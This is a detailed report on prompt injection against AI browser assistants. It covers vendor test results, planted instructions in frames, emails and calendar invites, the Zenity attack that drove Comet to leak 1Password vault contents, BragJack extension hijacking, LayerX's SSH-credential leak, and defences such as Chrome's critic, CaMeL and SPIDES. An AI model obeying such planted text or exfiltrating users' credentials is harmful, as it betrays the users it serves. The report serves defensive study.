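Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September 2026, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes, but adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

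The exception appears to be text that users paste into the conversation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the model as stronger against web pages and tools but weaker against pasted text. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also covers cases where the model follows instructions inside pasted text, and recommends marking such text in the user's message.

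Suppose a user copies a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a reply. Models learn to give the user's messages more authority than web pages, so the user unknowingly gives that authority to any instruction planted in the email. The headline success rates do not capture this, because Anthropic's tests define prompt injection as a malicious instruction in what a tool returns, such as a web page or an email the assistant opens itself. Pasting one email instead of giving the assistant the whole inbox limits what it can reach if it has no other access, but may also make this model more likely to follow a planted instruction.

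Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and faster model that Anthropic released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, it resisted attacks less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. That weakness is a concern for browser assistants that rely on screenshots, and an average across all settings would partly hide it.

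Resisting planted instructions is also separate from refusing a user's harmful requests. Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, more than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, although both did better than Haiku on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for Fable 5.2, which was released in November, but these are meant to stop users from misusing the model, not to stop a web page from redirecting it. Attackers easily redirected Mythos 5 in the browser test, so Fable 5.2's general ability is no reason to assume that it resists planted instructions well.

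### How often assistants meet hostile pages

A user's risk depends on how often the assistant reads a hostile page and on what happens when it does. Researchers have much better measurements of the outcomes than of the frequency. Chen and colleagues' collection shows that hostile pages exist, but they confirmed attacks on only 5.3% of pages that already looked suspicious, so the share in ordinary browsing must be much lower.

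Attacks on live websites may also be weaker than those in the tests. In Chen and colleagues' trials, the ready-made instructions, which drew on that collection, worked at most 4.0% of the time. Professionals did far better against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's browser test. The typical planted instruction may therefore be less dangerous today than the test results suggest, but this could change quickly if attacking browser assistants became profitable.

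With no reliable figure for exposure, the best one can do is work out the risk for several assumptions. The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack in a year if attacks on different pages are independent:

| Hostile pages read in a year | 0.1% success per page | 1% success per page | 2.3% success per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 90% |

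The 2.3% is the upper limit from the browser test with auto mode, not an estimate of the true rate. If an assistant reads 10,000 pages a year, one hostile page a year is a rate of one in 10,000, and 100 is a rate of one in 100. The yearly risk in the table ranges from negligible to near certainty, and most of that range comes from quantities nobody has measured well.

As with repeated attempts, the table probably overstates the risk to one user, since attacks that fail once may fail again for the same reason. The expected number of successful attacks across all users is the same whether or not the attacks are independent. But if they are not independent, there may be few successes for months and then many when someone finds an attack that works.

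Averages across the web are also less relevant to someone whom attackers are targeting. An attack on a public web page reaches an assistant only if the assistant visits that page, but anyone who knows an email address can send text to the inbox. An assistant that reads every message from strangers may therefore encounter far more attacks than one that only visits a few established shops, even if both read the same number of pages.

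### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures among the developers discussed here. Its cards separate coding, computer use and browsing, and give rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards. VentureBeat wrote that other developers did not provide the breakdown by setting found in the Opus 4.8 card. The coding rate alone would have been a poor guide to browser risk, since it was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 while the browser rate was 31.5%.

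The figures in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra allow some comparison between the company's own models, but they don't measure how ChatGPT performs in a browser with all its safeguards. The error rates that Perplexity helped publish are for a detector, not for Comet.

A company can look worse for publishing more test results, and a product is not necessarily less safe because its developer publishes fewer. A buyer who compared only the headline numbers might prefer a developer that had tested its assistant less thoroughly. The Gray Swan benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same attacks on each model. Anthropic's models did best on it, but Anthropic reported those results itself.

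Anthropic's browser test does not show how many ordinary tasks auto mode interrupts, so readers cannot tell how much convenience users give up for the zero attack success rate. The Opus 5 system card, published in July, also lacks results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money by attacking the latest model directly. Earlier cards included these results, but Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card.

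## Limits built into the browser that do not rely on the model's judgement

Training and probabilistic filters both depend on a model recognising that something is wrong. A browser can also apply fixed rules that hold whatever the model decides. The same-origin policy is one such rule, but assistants that carry information between sites have weakened it. Google has built a partial replacement into Chrome. Researchers have gone further with information-flow control, which uses fixed rules to label data by source and limit where it may go or what it may influence.

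### What is lost when one assistant reads several sites

Browsers have had the same-origin policy since 1995. It separates tabs from each other and a page from its frames, the areas where the page displays content from another site. Advertisements often appear in frames, and the policy stops an advertisement on a mail site from reading the messages around it.

An assistant that receives the whole page, including frames, can read content from both sites. An instruction planted in the advertisement can redirect the assistant to copy a message into the advertiser's form, and the browser treats this as ordinary typing. The separation between the sites then depends on whether the assistant resists such instructions.

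Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers for this weakness in late January and early February 2026. The two University of Washington researchers built test sites and asked each assistant to summarise pages, read other tabs and fill in text fields. Four of the seven had both of the abilities that the attack needs:

| Assistant | Reads frames from other sites | Types on the page when the user asks |
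|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes, with auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only by switching to agent mode |
| Brave Leo | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

The researchers carried out the whole attack on Atlas in agent mode. In one version, a hostile page obtained text from another site it displayed in a frame, and in the other, a hostile frame obtained text from the page around it. The second is the more realistic danger, because sites with private information usually restrict how other sites can embed them.

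Gemini, Claude and Comet refused the researchers' simple planted instructions. The study found that a successful injection could cross between sites in all three, but it did not find one that worked, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner had not set out to develop sophisticated ones. In April, they advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which could run its own code inside any page because it was an extension with access to every site.

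The other three browsers were safer mainly because their assistants did less. Firefox gave the model the main text of a page only when the user clicked a button, and showed the user what it had sent. Copilot read all the open tabs without asking, but it could not type on a page, so even if an attacker redirected it, it had no obvious way to pass on what it had read.

Some assistants also mixed information from different sites in their memory of earlier chats. If a user has visited a fake bank site, for example, such an assistant might later give the fraudster's phone number as the bank's, even if the site contained no planted instructions.

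The researchers notified every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent replies that the researchers considered thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. OpenAI had a point, since in the study's basic injection test the user told the assistant to follow the page's instructions. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did not respond. Perplexity also declined the report, but only after the paper came out, according to the University of Washington. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research.

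The results describe the browsers of early 2026. Since then, OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, and Copilot in Edge has become able to act on pages. The security company Zenity Labs redirected five assistants, including Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, at the Black Hat conference in August. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to redirect them.

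*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes similar failures in products it does not name. It recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to assistants, and Google's design for Chrome is an attempt to do this.

### How Chrome limits its assistant

Nathan Parker of the Chrome security team published the design in December 2025. One of his examples is an assistant that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes checks that would apply to such a task roughly in this order:

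1. A Gemini model, the planner, receives the user's request and the current page and proposes an action. Google regards this model as inherently vulnerable because it reads web content.
2. If the planner proposes a new site, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The design has one list of sites that the assistant may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The recipe site could be read-only, but the assistant has to click and type at the supermarket.
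3. Chrome withholds content from sites on neither list. An advertisement in a frame on the recipe page never reaches the model unless its site is on a list.
4. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planner has to propose another, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.
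5. Chrome asks the user to confirm before the assistant opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a password from Google Password Manager. The assistant also tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message.

Parker calls the design a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic defences. They divide as follows:

| Part of the design | Fixed rule or model |
|---|---|
| Deciding which sites are relevant | Model |
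| Withholding content from other sites and preventing actions there | Fixed rule |
| Restricting web addresses that the model composes to known public ones | Fixed rule |
| Checking each action against the user's goal | Model |
| Asking before the assistant opens a banking or medical site | Fixed rule, using a list of sites |
| Recognising a purchase or other consequential action | At least partly a model |
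| Scanning pages for planted instructions | Model |

The limit on sites is a fixed rule, but a model helps write the list it applies to. This is still an improvement, because the gating function does not receive web content, so a page cannot use its own text to get onto the list. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well the decision would withstand malicious input.

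Like the action filter in Claude Code's auto mode, the critic never reads planted text directly but has less information for judging an action. The description it receives comes from a planner that has read the page, so an attacker may still influence the critic indirectly.

Google first released a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the assistant may both read and act. That may explain why the Washington researchers, who tested Chrome weeks later, found that Gemini could read frames from other sites. In August, Berschadski (2026) described the design to business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* but did not mention separate lists. He wrote that Chrome requires human approval before "any high-stakes action", whereas Parker had promised only that the assistant would try to pause.

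Neither post gives an attack success rate, so Chrome's design cannot be compared numerically with Anthropic's auto mode. Google pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of these limits.

### Labels for data

Information-flow control applies to individual pieces of data, whereas Chrome's limits apply to whole sites. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether someone untrusted could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

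When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter version of each label. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only those who may read both may read it. For example, a text that combines a bank statement with a forum post is private because of the statement and untrusted because of the post. Before the assistant acts, an ordinary program checks the labels against a rule. Like a parameterised query, this check works without anyone having to recognise malicious text.

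The theory dates from the 1970s, but language models make it harder to apply. Anything a model has read may influence anything it writes, so once it has read one untrusted page, the software has to treat all its later output as untrusted. An assistant with only one model would soon have to ask the user before doing anything important.

Willison proposed a way around this in 2023, called the dual LLM pattern. One model, the planner, chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a second, quarantined model, which cannot take actions. The planner refers to the text by placeholders, so it can pass the text along without reading it.

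CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, combines this pattern with labels on data. The planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any outside text arrives. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and passes the outside text to the quarantined model when necessary. Data from outside carries labels, called capabilities, and policies permit or block tool calls based on them. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the policies can block some unsafe actions even if an attacker has corrupted the model's plan.

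*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance, and the software hides some tool results from it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely but was modestly less useful than unprotected systems. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its software for building AI agents.

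### An email that supplies the total but not the payee

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill their plumber has emailed. The bill is for £180, and the plumber is already a saved payee at the user's bank. The assistant has a payment tool with one slot for the payee and one for the amount. A system like CaMeL could handle the request like this:

1. The planner, which has read only the request, writes a plan: find the plumber's latest email, extract the total, look up the plumber in the bank's list of saved payees, and pay.
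2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the number 180. The software labels it untrusted because it came from an email.
3. The software finds the plumber's account in the saved list. It labels this value trusted because the user named the plumber and had saved the account.
4. The payment rule requires a trusted payee. It accepts an untrusted amount, as long as it is a number no higher than £200. Both conditions hold, so the software pays the plumber £180.

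Now suppose an attacker has forged the email convincingly enough for the assistant to select it. What the attacker can achieve depends on the rule and not on how persuasive the email is:

| What the forged email contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| A new account number and a request to use it | The plan takes the payee from the saved list. If a badly written plan took it from the email, the untrusted label would stop the payment. |
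| A total of £5,000 | The rule rejects the amount. |
| A total of £195 | The plumber receives £15 too much. |

The email can influence how much the plumber receives, up to £200, but not who receives the money. A bank or card issuer could also enforce a spending limit outside the browser.

The example depends on a payment tool with a separate slot for the payee. A browser assistant usually has only general actions such as clicking and typing, whose effects depend on the page. A web page also has no labels distinguishing the bank's own text from a message somebody else wrote.

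### SPIDES

In October 2026, Zverev, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft and two European institutes published a version for browsers in *SPIDES*. They argue that restoring the same-origin policy is the wrong goal, because many useful tasks have to move information between sites and many attacks never leave the site they start on.

In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and has accounts only on those sites. The operators add labels to parts of their page code. For example, a shop can mark customer reviews as untrusted and a saved card as readable only by the user and the shop. Parts inherit the label of the section they belong to, so operators don't have to label everything. On sites outside the list, SPIDES treats all content as untrusted and public, even if the page code labels it otherwise.

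The software then decides what the planner may read. It keeps one label for the planner's context, which is everything the planner has read so far. The label starts as trusted and public. If reading an item would make the label stricter, the software gives the planner a placeholder instead. On the shop's page, the planner receives the product's name and price, but only placeholders for the latest review and the card details.

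This partly solves the problem of web pages that contain legitimate directions. The assistant can follow the shop's instruction to choose a delivery slot because that text is trusted, while an instruction in a customer's review on the same page is hidden from it.

When the planner needs something from hidden text, it can either send a question to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another placeholder, or request access to the text itself. Reading the text makes the context's label stricter for the rest of the task.

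Before each action, the software applies one or both of two tests. The action passes the influence test if neither the context nor the data in the command contains anything untrusted. It passes the disclosure test if the destination site is among the permitted readers of both the context and the data in the command. The tests apply to different actions as follows:

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
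| Reading the page | None |
| Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site | Influence test |
| Doing the same on an untrusted site | Either test |
| Filling in a form on any site without submitting it | Either test |
| Running program code in the browser | Always blocked |

The rule is stricter on trusted sites because the user may be logged in there, so a click could place an order or delete an account. An action that only sends data has to pass just one of the two tests. Either nothing untrusted influenced the decision, in which case SPIDES assumes the user wanted the data to go there, or the receiving site already has permission to read the data. SPIDES asks the user to approve any action that fails these checks.

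SPIDES has no special rule for payees and totals. If the planner itself had read the plumber's email and the mail site had labelled it untrusted, the user would have to approve the click on "Pay", no matter which field the email had influenced.

### The test on MicroNet

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 invented websites, including a shop, a search engine and a social network, with 470 pages in total. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to cause an unauthorised action and half to leak private data.

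In 50 of the 56 attacks, the researchers replaced the main model's response with the commands an attacker would want whenever the planted instruction reached that model. This deliberately harsh setup measures what the rules stop after the model has failed. The other six attacks used false data instead of instructions, and the researchers left the models' responses unchanged.

No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models, in five rounds of testing. Combining the paper's results for the different kinds of task and attack gives these averages:

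| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 58.2% | 67.1% |

The attack success rates are weak evidence about the models themselves, because the researchers mostly chose the models' responses for them. With SPIDES, usefulness fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES because Anthropic's safety filters had been blocking some tasks that involved login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material from the main model.

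The zero in the SPIDES test follows from the system's rules as long as the assumptions behind them hold, and the test mainly checks that the software applies those rules correctly. The zero in Anthropic's browser test, by contrast, came from observing a limited number of scenarios.

One of those assumptions is that the user recognises malicious requests. In the attack tests, the simulated user refused every request that the attacker had influenced. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and a real user who approves requests out of habit would let some of these attacks through. The protection also roughly doubled the cost of running each task, from between $0.17 and $0.66 to between $0.37 and $1.42.

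The researchers also tested SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin policy to assistants by asking for approval when data moves between sites. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. In one attack, a private message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval. The attack worked in all 25 runs with SOPGuard and in none with SPIDES.

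SOPGuard also raised unnecessary alarms. In one ordinary task, the assistant had to check a discount on a loudspeaker by looking up its regular price on another site. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in only four. These results count against simply extending the same-origin policy, as Trail of Bits recommends, although limiting which sites an assistant can use can still reduce what it can reach if it is redirected.

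### Where the guarantees stop

Limiting which sites an assistant can use doesn't protect against hostile text on a site that the task requires. In OpenAI's example of the tax documents, the whole attack happens on the mail site, so Chrome would have to rely on its critic, its page scanner or the user to stop it. SPIDES can hide the attacker's email, but it treats a mail site as a single reader, whether a message is going to the user's accountant or to a stranger. Zverev and colleagues concede that it may therefore allow some leaks within a site.

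An attacker can also cause a wrong answer without breaking any rule. Suppose a user asks which of three hotels has the best reviews, and one hotel has planted text in its own reviews. The quarantined model may recommend that hotel, and no rule blocks the answer because it goes only to the user. The attacker succeeds if the user then books the hotel, even though the labels worked as designed.

False information can also redirect a fixed plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to assistants that work through screenshots. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's office tasks. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept at most 57%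 of the performance of leading models.

A planted instruction could not add a step to these plans, but an attacker could influence which branch the assistant took. In one demonstration, the plan included a click on a cookie notice. While following it, the assistant mistook an advertisement for the notice, clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for clicks. They tested two substitutes, comparing the screenshot with the page code and asking another model for a second opinion, and designed attacks that exploited weaknesses in each.

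The rules themselves can be too loose. If the payment rule in the plumber example accepted any payee named in an email, the labels would still be correct but would no longer protect the money. SPIDES has a similarly risky default, which treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. If a shop forgets to label its reviews, SPIDES trusts them as much as the shop's own text. If the user adds a dishonest site to the trusted list, its operator can label hostile text as trusted. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. MicroNet's labels were all accurate because the researchers wrote them, so the test does not show how well thousands of separate companies would label their own sites.

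The hardest cases are tasks in which untrusted text has to decide the action. If a user says "do whatever the school's email asks", a planner that has not read the email cannot determine whether to fill in a form, pay a fee or reply. CaMeL and FIDES both have difficulty with such tasks. SPIDES lets the planner read the email, but then asks the user to approve every click on a trusted site. In MicroNet, 15 of the 56 tasks depended on hidden data in some way, and SPIDES completed at least 92% of them with each model, assuming the user always answered correctly. The rules stop the assistant from acting on the email without approval, but they cannot establish whether the school really sent it, so the user has to decide whether to proceed.

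### BragJack and malicious extensions

All these limits assume that the browser and the assistant's own software are intact. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of demonstrations in which a malicious browser extension took over assistants from inside the browser. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported what the extension could do in each product:

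| Product | Control the assistant | Read files on the computer | Use camera and microphone | Take screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | No |

The method works only if the user has already installed the extension, and there were no reports of criminals using it. But the extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. The researchers considered Comet the worst case because its assistant had broad powers. On Comet, the extension could also obtain the user's browsing history.

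Google had fixed the Chrome weakness in January, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed a weakness in Edge, rated 4.2, in July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no entry in the public register of software flaws and rest on Forever Security's account, although all five vendors paid the company rewards.

An ordinary extension can change web pages, but it isn't supposed to open files or switch on the camera. The assistants could do such things and accepted commands from the developer's servers, and the extension could pass off its own commands as the developer's. Training the model to distrust web pages or labelling web content would not help, because the commands did not appear to come from a web page. SPIDES explicitly leaves attacks on the browser to other defences. A spending limit enforced by a bank or card issuer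 would still apply, since an extension in the user's browser cannot change it.

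## Passwords, passkeys and logged-in sessions

Another way to limit a redirected assistant is to keep the user's credentials (the passwords, codes and keys that prove to a site who someone is) away from it. Several companies now let an assistant log in without reading the password. This protects the password, but the assistant can still act as the user during the logged-in session.

An attacker who obtains a password can log in from their own computer, perhaps weeks later, until the user changes it. An attacker who redirects an assistant in a logged-in session doesn't learn the password and has to work through the assistant while the session lasts. That can still be long enough to send an email, place an order or copy a list of customers. The risks depend on how the assistant gets into the account:

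| How the assistant gets in | What it could disclose if redirected | What it could do if redirected |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the password into the chat | The password and anything in the account | Act in the account, log in again, and re-enter the password when the site asks for it |
| The assistant can read saved passwords | Every password it can open and anything in those accounts | Act in any of those accounts, and possibly lock the user out of the password manager |
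| A password manager fills in the password | The username and anything in the account, but not the password | Act in the account, and ask the user to approve more logins |
| The user signs in and hands over the session | Anything in the account, but not the password | Act in the account, including during later tasks if the session persists |

### Typing the password into the chat

When a user types a password into the chat, the model receives it along with the text of web pages the assistant reads. If the assistant follows an attacker's instructions on one of those pages, it can send the attacker the password. It can also re-enter the password when a site asks for it before an account change, so that check no longer protects the user.

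OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises users against typing passwords into messages and suggests "takeover mode" instead, in which they control the browser themselves. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells them never to enter passwords in the conversation. Someone who has already done so can change the password, but has to change it on every site where they used it.

### When the assistant can open the password manager

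A password manager such as 1Password keeps logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in through a browser extension. While the extension is unlocked, anyone at the keyboard can use it, and a browser assistant can do much of what that person can.

Zenity (2026) showed that Perplexity's Comet could be made to send passwords from a user's 1Password vault to an attacker. The user only had to ask Comet to handle a calendar invitation containing a planted instruction while the 1Password extension was unlocked. In a more serious version, Comet changed the 1Password account's password and disclosed the other details an attacker needs to take over the account. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the user in to the vault on 1Password's website.

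In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) stress that the attack did not break 1Password's encryption and that the assistant could do only what a signed-in user could do. That is accurate, but it also describes a confused deputy, since the extension could not detect that the request came from a stranger. They list several limits that still applied: the extension fills in a login only on the site saved with it, prompts the user before filling in a card number, and opens one item at a time, with no command to export the whole vault. Opening items one at a time slows a theft, but an assistant that can open one item can go on to the next.

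Zenity wrote that Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem in the browser before the March disclosure, but The Decoder reported that users who kept the default settings remained exposed because they had to turn on most of the new protections themselves. 1Password had added options to disable automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before filling in a password, and Comet let users block the assistant from chosen sites.

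In July 2026, 1Password introduced "Agentic Mode", a protection that is on by default. It hides the extension's interface when a compatible assistant takes control, and the assistant can then use only the logins that the user has approved for the current task (Cohen and Culea, 2026, *1Password for Claude*). Cohen and Culea write that the mode supports other assistants besides Claude but do not name them, so a Comet user cannot tell from the announcement whether the mode would have prevented Zenity's attack.

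### Letting a password manager fill in the password

The July announcement also launched an integration that lets Claude log in without receiving the password. 1Password had built an earlier version for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, as it explained in 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for browser use AI agents*. In the version for Claude, 1Password describes the login as follows:

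1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login, naming the site and sometimes giving a short reason. 1Password treats the request as an unverified claim and uses it only to find matching logins.
2. The 1Password app on the user's computer shows the request. The user can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.
3. The app sends the approved login in encrypted form to the 1Password extension, which holds it in memory and never writes it to disk.
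4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches the site saved with the login, fills in the details and submits the form.
5. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields. Claude then starts reading the page again and learns only whether the login worked.

Claude can see the login's title, the username or email address, and the saved web addresses, so a redirected Claude could disclose those. To steal the password, an attacker would have to defeat 1Password's software as well as the model. The check in step 4 also helps against fraudulent sites. The extension fills in nothing on a perfect copy of a bank's login page, because the address does not match, even if both Claude and the user believe the page is real.

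The user's approval covers the login but not what Claude does afterwards. Cohen and Culea give the example of a business owner who asks Claude for a revenue summary from Stripe, a payments company. The owner approves the login, but that login may also let Claude issue refunds. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks and says its guarantees do not cover "the agent's behavior once a session exists". In OpenAI's demonstration with the resignation letter, the letter would still have gone to the chief executive even if a password manager had protected the email password.

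1Password discards its temporary copy of the login when the task is complete, or after nine hours at the latest. The browser can stay logged in to the account after that, because the site's cookie can remain until it expires or the user logs out.

The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* concludes that it is not yet clear whether the approach withstands prompt injection. There is good reason to think the design prevents a web page from tricking Claude into revealing the password, but it relies entirely on Anthropic's safeguards to prevent misuse of the account. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* warns that browser-based AI "still carries risk" and asks users to check each approval request. The integration is in beta for paying Claude users with a Mac.

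Google offers a similar arrangement in Chrome. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Google Password Manager can sign in to a site for Gemini, with the user's permission, without sharing the password. The permission can last, because Chrome keeps a list of sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically. The user can delete sites from this list in Chrome's settings. 1Password asks again in every new session, which is less convenient but gives the user another chance to notice a login that the task does not require.

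Gemini Spark, a Google assistant that can continue some tasks after the user's computer is off, became able to use Chrome's logins and saved passwords in the summer of 2026. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use your Chrome logins and saved passwords* reported that the user has to grant this access and that Google initially offered it only in the United States. When Spark works in a remote browser instead of the user's own, it stops at each login page until the user signs in.

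Bitwarden, another password manager, has released a developer toolkit, the Agent Access SDK. According to Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything*, the user approves each request and the toolkit releases one login instead of the whole vault. The toolkit passes the login to a program as environment variables, which are values the program receives when it starts, rather than filling in a field on a web page. The program can read these variables, so the password stays hidden from the model only if the assistant cannot make the program reveal them. For API keys, the passwords that programs use with each other, Bitwarden also supports a gateway that fetches the key itself, so the assistant never handles it. Bitwarden called the toolkit a "very early alpha", advised testers to use sample data, and had not yet released its planned browser extension.

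### Handing over a session

In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user signs in through a form that hides the password from the model, and the assistant then continues in the logged-in session. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, that the user can inspect the site before typing anything, and that OpenAI does not store the username or password.

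The session then stays available for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that this lasting access matters more than the hidden password, because the saved cookie also removes the need for a second check, such as a one-time code. The browser also keeps running when the user's own computer is off, so there may be nobody watching it. To end a session, the user has to clear the site's data in the cloud browser's settings.

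A planted instruction that ChatGPT reads next week, during an unrelated task, might therefore reach an account the user signed in to today. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before opening a new site, but a site where the user has already signed in is unlikely to count as new.

A separate browser has the advantage of starting with no logged-in sessions. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app is separate, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, whereas OpenAI's Chrome extension and Google's auto browse can use sites where the user is already signed in. Signing in to one shop in a separate browser exposes only that shop account, while running the assistant in an everyday browser may also expose the user's email, their employer's systems and accounts they have forgotten about. An assistant that runs logged out can't misuse any of these sessions.

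### LayerX's test of six products

In June 2026, the cybersecurity company LayerX published its BioShocking research, which tested five AI browsers and the Claude extension for Chrome. All six copied login details out of an account and gave them to the simulated attacker. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that none of the assistants flagged this as a violation of its rules.

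The details were SSH credentials, which programmers use to log in to remote computers. They were in a repository, or project folder, on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The attack worked when the user was signed in to GitHub in the same browser and asked the assistant to complete a task on a malicious page. LayerX used a harmless text file, so no real secrets leaked.

The user's logged-in GitHub session let the assistants open the file without the user's password, and the file contained a credential for something else. A password manager therefore can't protect a password from the assistant if the user has also left a copy in an email, document or piece of code that the assistant can read.

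LayerX reported the weakness to all six vendors months before publication, with these results:

| Product | Date of LayerX's report | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
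| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which failed |

On 2 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, was still warning the public about the attack in *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026). LayerX listed only Atlas as fixed, and OpenAI withdrew Atlas five weeks later. LayerX did not test the products that replaced it.

LayerX does not report how many attempts it made or how many failed, so its result shows that the attack can work but not how often. LayerX also writes that the same approach could make an assistant change passwords or install malicious software, but in its test the assistants only copied text. Still, six products from six companies failed in the same way, so a mistake in one product's code is an unlikely explanation.

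LayerX recommends that assistants ask the user before reading anything in a logged-in account. This would have given the user a chance to stop the attack. But it would also interrupt almost every useful task in an inbox, and users might soon approve the requests without reading them.

### What one-time codes and passkeys add

A one-time code is a short number that a site requests in addition to the password. It may arrive by text message or email, or come from an authenticator app. The app and the site share a secret number, and each calculates a new code from it and the current time, usually every 30 seconds. Someone who has stolen only the password cannot produce the code.

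One-time codes can still leak if the user types them into the chat or the assistant can read the messages in which they arrive. The attacker then has to use the code before it expires. 1Password can fill in both passwords and codes for Claude without showing them to the model. But if a user keeps both in one vault, an attacker who gets into the vault gets both.

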